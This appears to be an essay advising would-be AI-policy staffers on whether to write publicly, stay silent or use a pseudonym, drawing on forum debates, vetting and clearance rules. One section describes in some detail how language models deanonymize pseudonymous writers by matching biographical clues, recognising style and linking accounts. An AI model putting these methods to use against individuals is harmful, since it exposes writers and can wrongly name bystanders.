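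Someone answering a career question on the EA Forum was more cautious, and thought that people who want to be congressional staffers or work at think tanks should be thoughtful about how they present themselves online. In their view, it matters more early in a career to earn trust by doing excellent work, even on somebody else's agenda. Being known is still "really important", but it may be enough to be known to a small group of people who can vouch for the person directly. Two ways to become known to such people are publishing in policy outlets and talking to experts while researching a topic.

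Schneider disagrees about the outlets. He thinks *Foreign Affairs* will probably reject a beginner's article, or make the prose bland and print it under a byline nobody notices. He may be right for someone trying to build an audience, but a beginner who needs five people to vouch for them has less use for one. An editor's approval could also reassure a cautious office that the writer is sensible.

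Most of this advice is compatible with a middle course of writing under one's own name about narrow policy questions in a measured tone. The graduate could put aside the essay on human extinction and write about what CAISI would need in order to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, or how the Commerce Department could catch smuggled chips. A hiring manager could see from either essay whether the graduate understands the technology and the agency. Neither essay requires an opinion about extinction, and somebody looking for an embarrassing quote would find little in either.

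The obvious drawback is that the graduate leaves out what they most wanted to say. An official might read a dozen sensible essays on chip smuggling without learning that the writers fear something much worse. The middle course also doesn't conceal an employer or a fellowship with ties to effective altruism.

### Whether silence is fair to others

Some arguments for using one's name have nothing to do with getting a job. One is the objection from the 2022 forum discussion that people who hide leave those who use their names more exposed. If only a few people express a view under their own names, opponents can treat them as cranks and attack them one at a time.

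Saying that silence is different from lying answers a charge of dishonesty, but the objection was mainly about leaving others to take the criticism alone, which even an entirely honest person can do. A better defence of silence is that one unknown graduate's essay does very little to protect the others, while the same graduate might do a lot of good in an agency, though everyone else can reason the same way.

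The donations author sees this problem in political giving. If everyone who understood AI safety refused to donate, the politicians who champion it would be left "high and dry" against well-funded opponents. The author's quiz is meant to avoid this by asking only the people best suited to government to hold back. The same rule could apply to writing, excusing a graduate who is applying for federal jobs this year but not an engineer who vaguely imagines being offered a government job one day. The author has met many people who say they must stay neutral, including some with no plans to enter government, and is "pretty skeptical" of their reasons.

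Jeff Kaufman, an engineer who uses his own name almost everywhere online, has a more personal reason. He wants people to know about the good things he does and to hold the bad things against him, because that keeps him honest. He would not write some of his old blog posts today, but he will at most add a note at the top retracting them, since he does not want to hide something just because it turned out to reflect badly on him. He also finds that a single identity helps him meet people who share several of his interests.

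This is an attractive way to live, and admitting mistakes could even impress a careful employer. But a retraction only helps with people who open the post and read the note, and a hostile article could quote the old text without it. Kaufman acknowledges that he is well established as an engineer and not very worried about employment. A 22-year-old applying to a congressional office has less protection.

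One commenter on the donations post made a bolder argument. Withholding a donation after weighing its effect on one's career seemed typical of Democrats, the commenter thought, and some Republicans would find such caution more off-putting than the donation. The commenter pointed to Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer whose posts are far more provocative than any donation record and who has had real influence on policy, and suggested that people who admire that consider saying what they think and defending it.

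Another user replied that neither party would be likely to appoint Hanania, and that he had probably lost influence on the right by turning against Trump. They added that Republican politicians and their staff are as calculating about their careers as Democrats are. The first commenter conceded that Hanania was probably a bad example of what hiring officials want, but doubted that he would have become so popular if he were the kind of person who censors himself. The other user answered that this depends on whether the goal is to serve in government or to become a widely read writer.

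That seems right, and it limits what the example can show. Hanania gained his reach through provocation, and he holds no government post. Someone who mainly wants to change what people think about AI could reasonably choose reach over a government post, but that choice makes little sense for someone whose plan depends on getting hired. Even the user who defended caution thought the world would be worse if everyone censored themselves as much as Washington careers encourage.

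A former civil servant wrote on the EA Forum that they had kept their ties to effective altruism quiet for most of their career, mentioning them only in trusted settings and sometimes deliberately distancing themselves from the movement. They later decided to be more open, especially about giving to effective charities, because they wanted such giving to become normal and thought this would not happen unless people could see others doing it. They also found that most people they met either had not heard of effective altruism or had a neutral to positive view once they heard it explained.

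By then the writer worked at an organisation with links to the movement, and their role was already somewhat publicly associated with it. They had less to lose by being open than a new civil servant would have, and years of caution had kept their options open. They still worried about what it might mean if they ever ran for office. Their story supports speaking up eventually, but it is also a fairly good argument for waiting.

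### The people nobody hears about

Nearly all the evidence in favour of writing comes from people for whom it worked. Schneider lists newsletter writers, including Ball, who got jobs in the Trump administration, and others whose careers took off. He does not say how many people wrote every week for a year and never received an offer. Nobody seems to have counted them, or the applicants who were turned down because of an old essay and never found out why. It is even harder to find the people who wrote nothing but whom an employer might have noticed if they had written.

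Writing and silence both look safer than they are, because the rejections caused by writing and the opportunities missed through silence often go unseen. No figures show which effect is larger. Successful writers may also differ from other applicants in ways that matter more than the writing. Someone who can produce 75 essays in 16 months and already knows people in the next administration would probably have done well by some other route.

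Schneider tells his readers to discount heavily any career advice they hear, including his own, because almost everyone recommends whatever they did themselves.

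## The case for a pseudonym, and whether one still protects the writer

A graduate who followed Schneider's advice to nervous writers could post the essay on human extinction under a pseudonym, see how readers respond, and leave nothing under their own name for a vetting officer to find. For a long time this protected moderately careful writers fairly well, because unmasking an ordinary account took more effort than it was worth. Unmasking became much easier during 2026.

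### What a pseudonym offers

The 2022 reply *Consider not changing your forum username to your real name* recommended staying private. A commenter thought it had missed a possibly crucial point, "option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open. A pseudonymous writer can reveal their name later if that becomes useful, but someone who loses a job for posting under their real name cannot become anonymous again.

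A pseudonymous writer's option to reveal their name later is most useful if they don't yet know what career they want. But revealing it means taking responsibility for everything the account posted. A graduate who wants credit for five good essays also has to answer for four hundred comments, so the option stays useful only if they would be willing to sign all of them.

A pseudonym also makes it easier to try out half-formed ideas. One pseudonymous EA Forum user said it had helped them practise posting at all. Under their real name, they would have had to consider whether someone outside the movement might find each comment while searching for them. They also felt allowed to think more thoughts.

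A pseudonym also makes it easier to criticise allies, as another commenter on the 2022 reply pointed out. A graduate who thinks a well-known AI safety group is exaggerating its evidence may hesitate to say so under their own name if the group's funders also pay for fellowships. Some people would not take part without a pseudonym. In the comments on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a forum post from early 2023, someone long involved in effective altruism said they now had a professional job where reputation mattered, and did everything online under a pseudonym. They feared that a real-name norm would leave the discussion to "professional EAs".

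### What it costs

The most obvious drawback of a pseudonym is that employers cannot give the graduate credit for work they don't know about. The graduate can partly solve this by privately telling a trusted employer which account is theirs. But anyone who knows could tell someone else, and a congressional office that likes the essays may still not want to be associated with them.

Readers also have less reason to trust a pseudonym. This hardly matters for an abstract argument, which they can check for themselves. Mathematicians, for example, accepted a proof from an anonymous poster on the message board 4chan. But trust matters a lot when the writer claims expertise or reports what they have seen, because readers can't verify that "a federal employee" attended the meeting. An essay about how AI systems fail therefore loses less credibility under a pseudonym than one about what happens inside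 an AI lab.

The user who had found it easier to post also admitted to using fewer caveats, blurting things out, and feeling little obligation to seem thoughtful or nice. They thought this might be lowering the quality of the forum. Such carelessness is also a career risk for someone who wants a government job, because writers who feel hidden are more likely to insult people, and insults hurt Neera Tanden's nomination more than her policy views did.

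### The dispute over burner accounts

Much of the EA Forum's argument about anonymity concerns burner accounts, which people create for one or a few posts and then abandon. The argument intensified after the FTX collapse, when many critics of effective altruism were posting from burners. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* treats them as a sign that the community was failing at something, and calls some of the comments "actual cowardice".

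Commenters disagreed about whether the critics had anything to fear. One suspected that people posted anonymously because they had heard that critics suffered for speaking up, and that their anonymity then made the danger look real to everyone else. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said it ignored applicants' forum history and relied mainly on test tasks. The same commenter had heard of one person who lost an opportunity elsewhere because of views in their public writing, but had heard this only from the person who was turned down.

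One burner user was afraid of journalists looking for someone to quote, and of what would come up on Google. They weren't worried about effective altruists at all, and happily defended the same opinions at a local group. Their fear of outside readers is closer to the graduate's problem, since a federal hiring manager has no reason to share the forum's tolerance for odd opinions.

Most complaints about burner accounts do not apply to a pseudonym someone has used for years, because it has a reputation to lose. One person can run several burners to fake agreement, or use one to make an accusation that threatens someone's reputation while risking nothing themselves. Defenders of burners replied that a frightened employee may have no other safe way to speak, and that an anonymous accusation can lead other witnesses to compare notes. A lasting pseudonym can also become an asset if the writer reveals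 their name, whereas a burner leaves almost nothing to claim credit for.

### Matching accounts to people

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that language models can do much of the work that a skilled investigator used to do by hand. Their method has three main stages:

1. A language model reads an account's posts and extracts clues to the writer's identity, such as jobs, places and interests.
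2. Software turns each summary into a string of numbers, arranged so that similar people get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. A stronger model compares the candidates on this shortlist, then picks one or declines to guess.

The researchers also score how confident the system is in each match, so that an attacker can act only on the surest ones.

They report recall and precision. Suppose 100 pseudonymous accounts each belong to someone in the candidate pool, and the system names a person for 75 of them and declines to guess on the other 25. If 68 of those names are right, its recall is 68%, because it identified 68 of the 100 people, and its precision is about 91%, because 68 of its 75 answers were correct. A stricter system would make fewer guesses and get a larger share of them right, so its recall would fall and its precision would rise.

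Lermen and colleagues reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best older method had almost no recall. That method adapted a well-known attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The team used three sets of accounts, and the table gives recall at the stricter 99% precision.

| What the system had to match | Candidates | Recall | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
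| LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The LinkedIn test is the closest to what a vetting office would do, since it starts with a known person and looks for their hidden account. With 90% of its matches correct, the system found the right account for 68% of people when there were 1,000 candidates and about 55% when there were 89,000. In the film test, people who revealed more were easier to find. At the same precision, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

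In a separate experiment, an AI agent with web search started from the pseudonymous profiles of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile, far less than the cost of hiring a human investigator for several hours.

None of these people was trying very hard to hide. The Hacker News users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before testing. For the Reddit tests, they split individual users' accounts in two. Someone who keeps a separate account and never mentions their university, city or job would be harder to find, and the researchers concede that their recall figures may be too high for such people. They argue that the system should still make few false matches. If they are right, a confident match deserves to be taken seriously even when the writer has been careful.

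Writers can be identified even if they leave out names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested systems on 822 interviews that a language model wrote, based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best systems with web search identified just under half of these people. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects a system could identify, and at least one system still identified the subject in 85% of them. The subjects had public web pages that described their work, which made them easier to find than a typical graduate.

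### Recognising a writer from 125 words

The systems in these experiments mainly used what people said about themselves. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a model could identify her without such clues. She gave 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television comedy to Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers.

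Piper describes the tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She had turned off the memory feature, and a friend got the same result on his own computer. The model's explanations were often nonsense, and she suspects it was picking up stylistic habits that it couldn't describe.

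Other writers soon tried it, with mixed results:

- Megan McArdle, a columnist, needed 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel, according to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026).
- Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage from his own 2019 book, as Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the book in training.
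- Jeff Kaufman found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised three recent paragraphs of his, but none recognised his college application drafts from 2003.
- Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish AI researcher, gave Claude two short messages 30 times. As Järviniemi describes in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, it named him in 12 runs and another Finnish writer in 17.

Opus 4.8 seemed worse than Opus 4.7 at identifying writers from their text. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Opus 4.8 refused more often and never correctly guessed its author, a self-described minor internet presence whom Opus 4.7 had often identified. Some commenters also saw a decline, though one had been recognised from 500 words of an unpublished post. They could not tell whether Anthropic had trained the model not to answer or it had lost the ability.

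By November, a pseudonym no longer reliably hid a writer from newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no web search and no list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. Claude models refused under 2% of requests.

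### Writing under two names

Piper also tested passages by friends who publish little under their real names, and Claude could not tell who wrote them. This is probably the most useful result for the graduate, because a model can connect a style to a name only if it was trained on enough writing under that name.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Before showing the model a review, they had it rate its familiarity with each reviewer. It named none of the reviewers it rated as unknown, but 76% of those it rated as most familiar. On Reddit, where the answer was a username rather than a person's name, Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there.

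So a graduate who has only ever written under a pseudonym is fairly safe from this kind of test. A model that recognised their style would return the pseudonym, which the reader already knows. The method that Lermen and colleagues used could still find the graduate by matching biographical details to a LinkedIn profile, even without any essays under their real name.

Someone who writes under both a real name and a pseudonym is much easier to identify. The conference reviewers were in roughly this position, since most academic reviewers publish papers under their own names. The risk also grows over time. Suppose the graduate posts pseudonymous essays in 2026, joins a think tank in 2028 and signs 20 reports there. A model trained in 2029 could learn the style from the reports and recognise it in the old essays, which people may have copied elsewhere online. Deleting the essays would not remove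 them from models already trained on them.

This weakens the option-value argument. The usual plan is to begin under a pseudonym and build a public name later, but building a public name makes the pseudonym easy to unmask, so the writer may not get to choose when to reveal it. A burner account doesn't protect an active forum user much either, because a model may link a single comment from it to the user's main account.

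Having an AI rewrite the text helps hide the writer a little. In tests by Desai and colleagues, rewriting cut one model's success at identifying authors from about 41% to 15% on private reviews, but only from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. It gave the least protection to the writers most familiar to the models. It also makes an essay read like machine writing, which would impress few employers.

Bystanders are also at risk, because a chatbot can name the wrong person. When Piper gave Claude messages from a friend with little public writing, it named two other members of the same small chat group. An official who pasted an ugly anonymous comment into a chatbot might get the name of an innocent person from the writer's circle. Clearance investigators must make serious efforts to verify who wrote a post, but a congressional office choosing among 200 applicants can act on a guess.

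It is unknown how often government offices run such checks, and vetters in a hurry may still miss statements that are hard to find. But anyone with a suspicion, such as a rival applicant or a journalist, can now test it with a chatbot in a minute.

### Two accounts that reporters traced

Two cases from 2025 show what can happen to an official or nominee when someone links a pseudonym to them. In both, reporters seem to have made the link by ordinary means.

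In February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* linked Marko Elez to a deleted X account that had posted racist messages, including "Normalize Indian hate". Archived posts showed the account had once used a handle containing his name. Elez, 25, worked at the Treasury for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. He resigned on the day the newspaper asked the White House about the account. Vice President JD Vance then argued for bringing him back, Trump agreed, and Musk said the next day that Elez would return. Court filings later placed him at the Social Security Administration.

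In August 2025, Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In September, CNN reported that Antoni had used a since-deleted Twitter account, under more than one name, to post sexually degrading attacks on Kamala Harris and derogatory remarks about gay people. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of the month. Economists from both parties had already questioned his qualifications and some Republican senators had doubts, so the account may not have been the deciding factor.

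Elez had powerful defenders and a job that needed no Senate vote, while Antoni needed the votes of senators who were already hesitating. Neither case involved a policy essay, and a sober pseudonymous post about AI would make a much duller story. But deleting their accounts did not help either man.

### Duties that apply under any name

A candidate who writes under a pseudonym has the same duty to disclose information to a clearance investigator as any other candidate. Applicants must list other names they have used, including aliases, on Standard Form 86. It is not obvious whether an online pen name counts, so a candidate with a long-running pseudonym should ask the sponsoring agency's security office before signing the form.

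An investigator may also ask about online activity in the interview. Lying would do far more harm than a sober essay could, because the clearance guidelines treat deliberately lying to an investigator as a serious concern in itself, and a false statement to a federal investigator can be a crime. Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, also use polygraph tests. Scientists dispute how well these work, but a candidate who is anxious about a secret account may struggle with questions about concealment even if the account is harmless.

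Investigators also worry about blackmail. The guidelines cover concealed conduct that leaves a person open to pressure, so the risk depends largely on what the candidate would do to keep the account secret. Someone who would merely be embarrassed if a colleague found their essays is a smaller risk than someone who believes exposure would end their career, even if the essays are identical. Under the guidelines, steps that reduce the pressure count in the candidate's favor, and telling the investigator about the account is an obvious one.

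People who gain access to highly classified material usually have to submit related writing to the government before publishing it, often for the rest of their lives. Using a pseudonym doesn't exempt them from this requirement, called prepublication review. In 2008 a former CIA officer published a critical memoir under a pseudonym without the agency's approval. The government sued him for breaking his secrecy agreement and won. An official with such an agreement who posts about AI and national security from an old forum account could be breaking it even if the posts reveal no secrets. Ethics rules also bar federal employees from taking outside pay for writing that relates to their official duties, which could rule out a paid pseudonymous newsletter on AI policy.

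Guidance from the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act's limits on partisan activity, also says federal employees may not use an alias to do anything the Act forbids. Most employees may praise or attack a candidate online in their own time, but not while on duty or in a federal building. Staff at the intelligence agencies and some other offices face tighter limits, even at home. No federal employee covered by the Act may ask for political donations at any time, so a pseudonymous post urging readers to give money to a congressional candidate who supports AI safety would break the law, even if the employee wrote it off duty at home.
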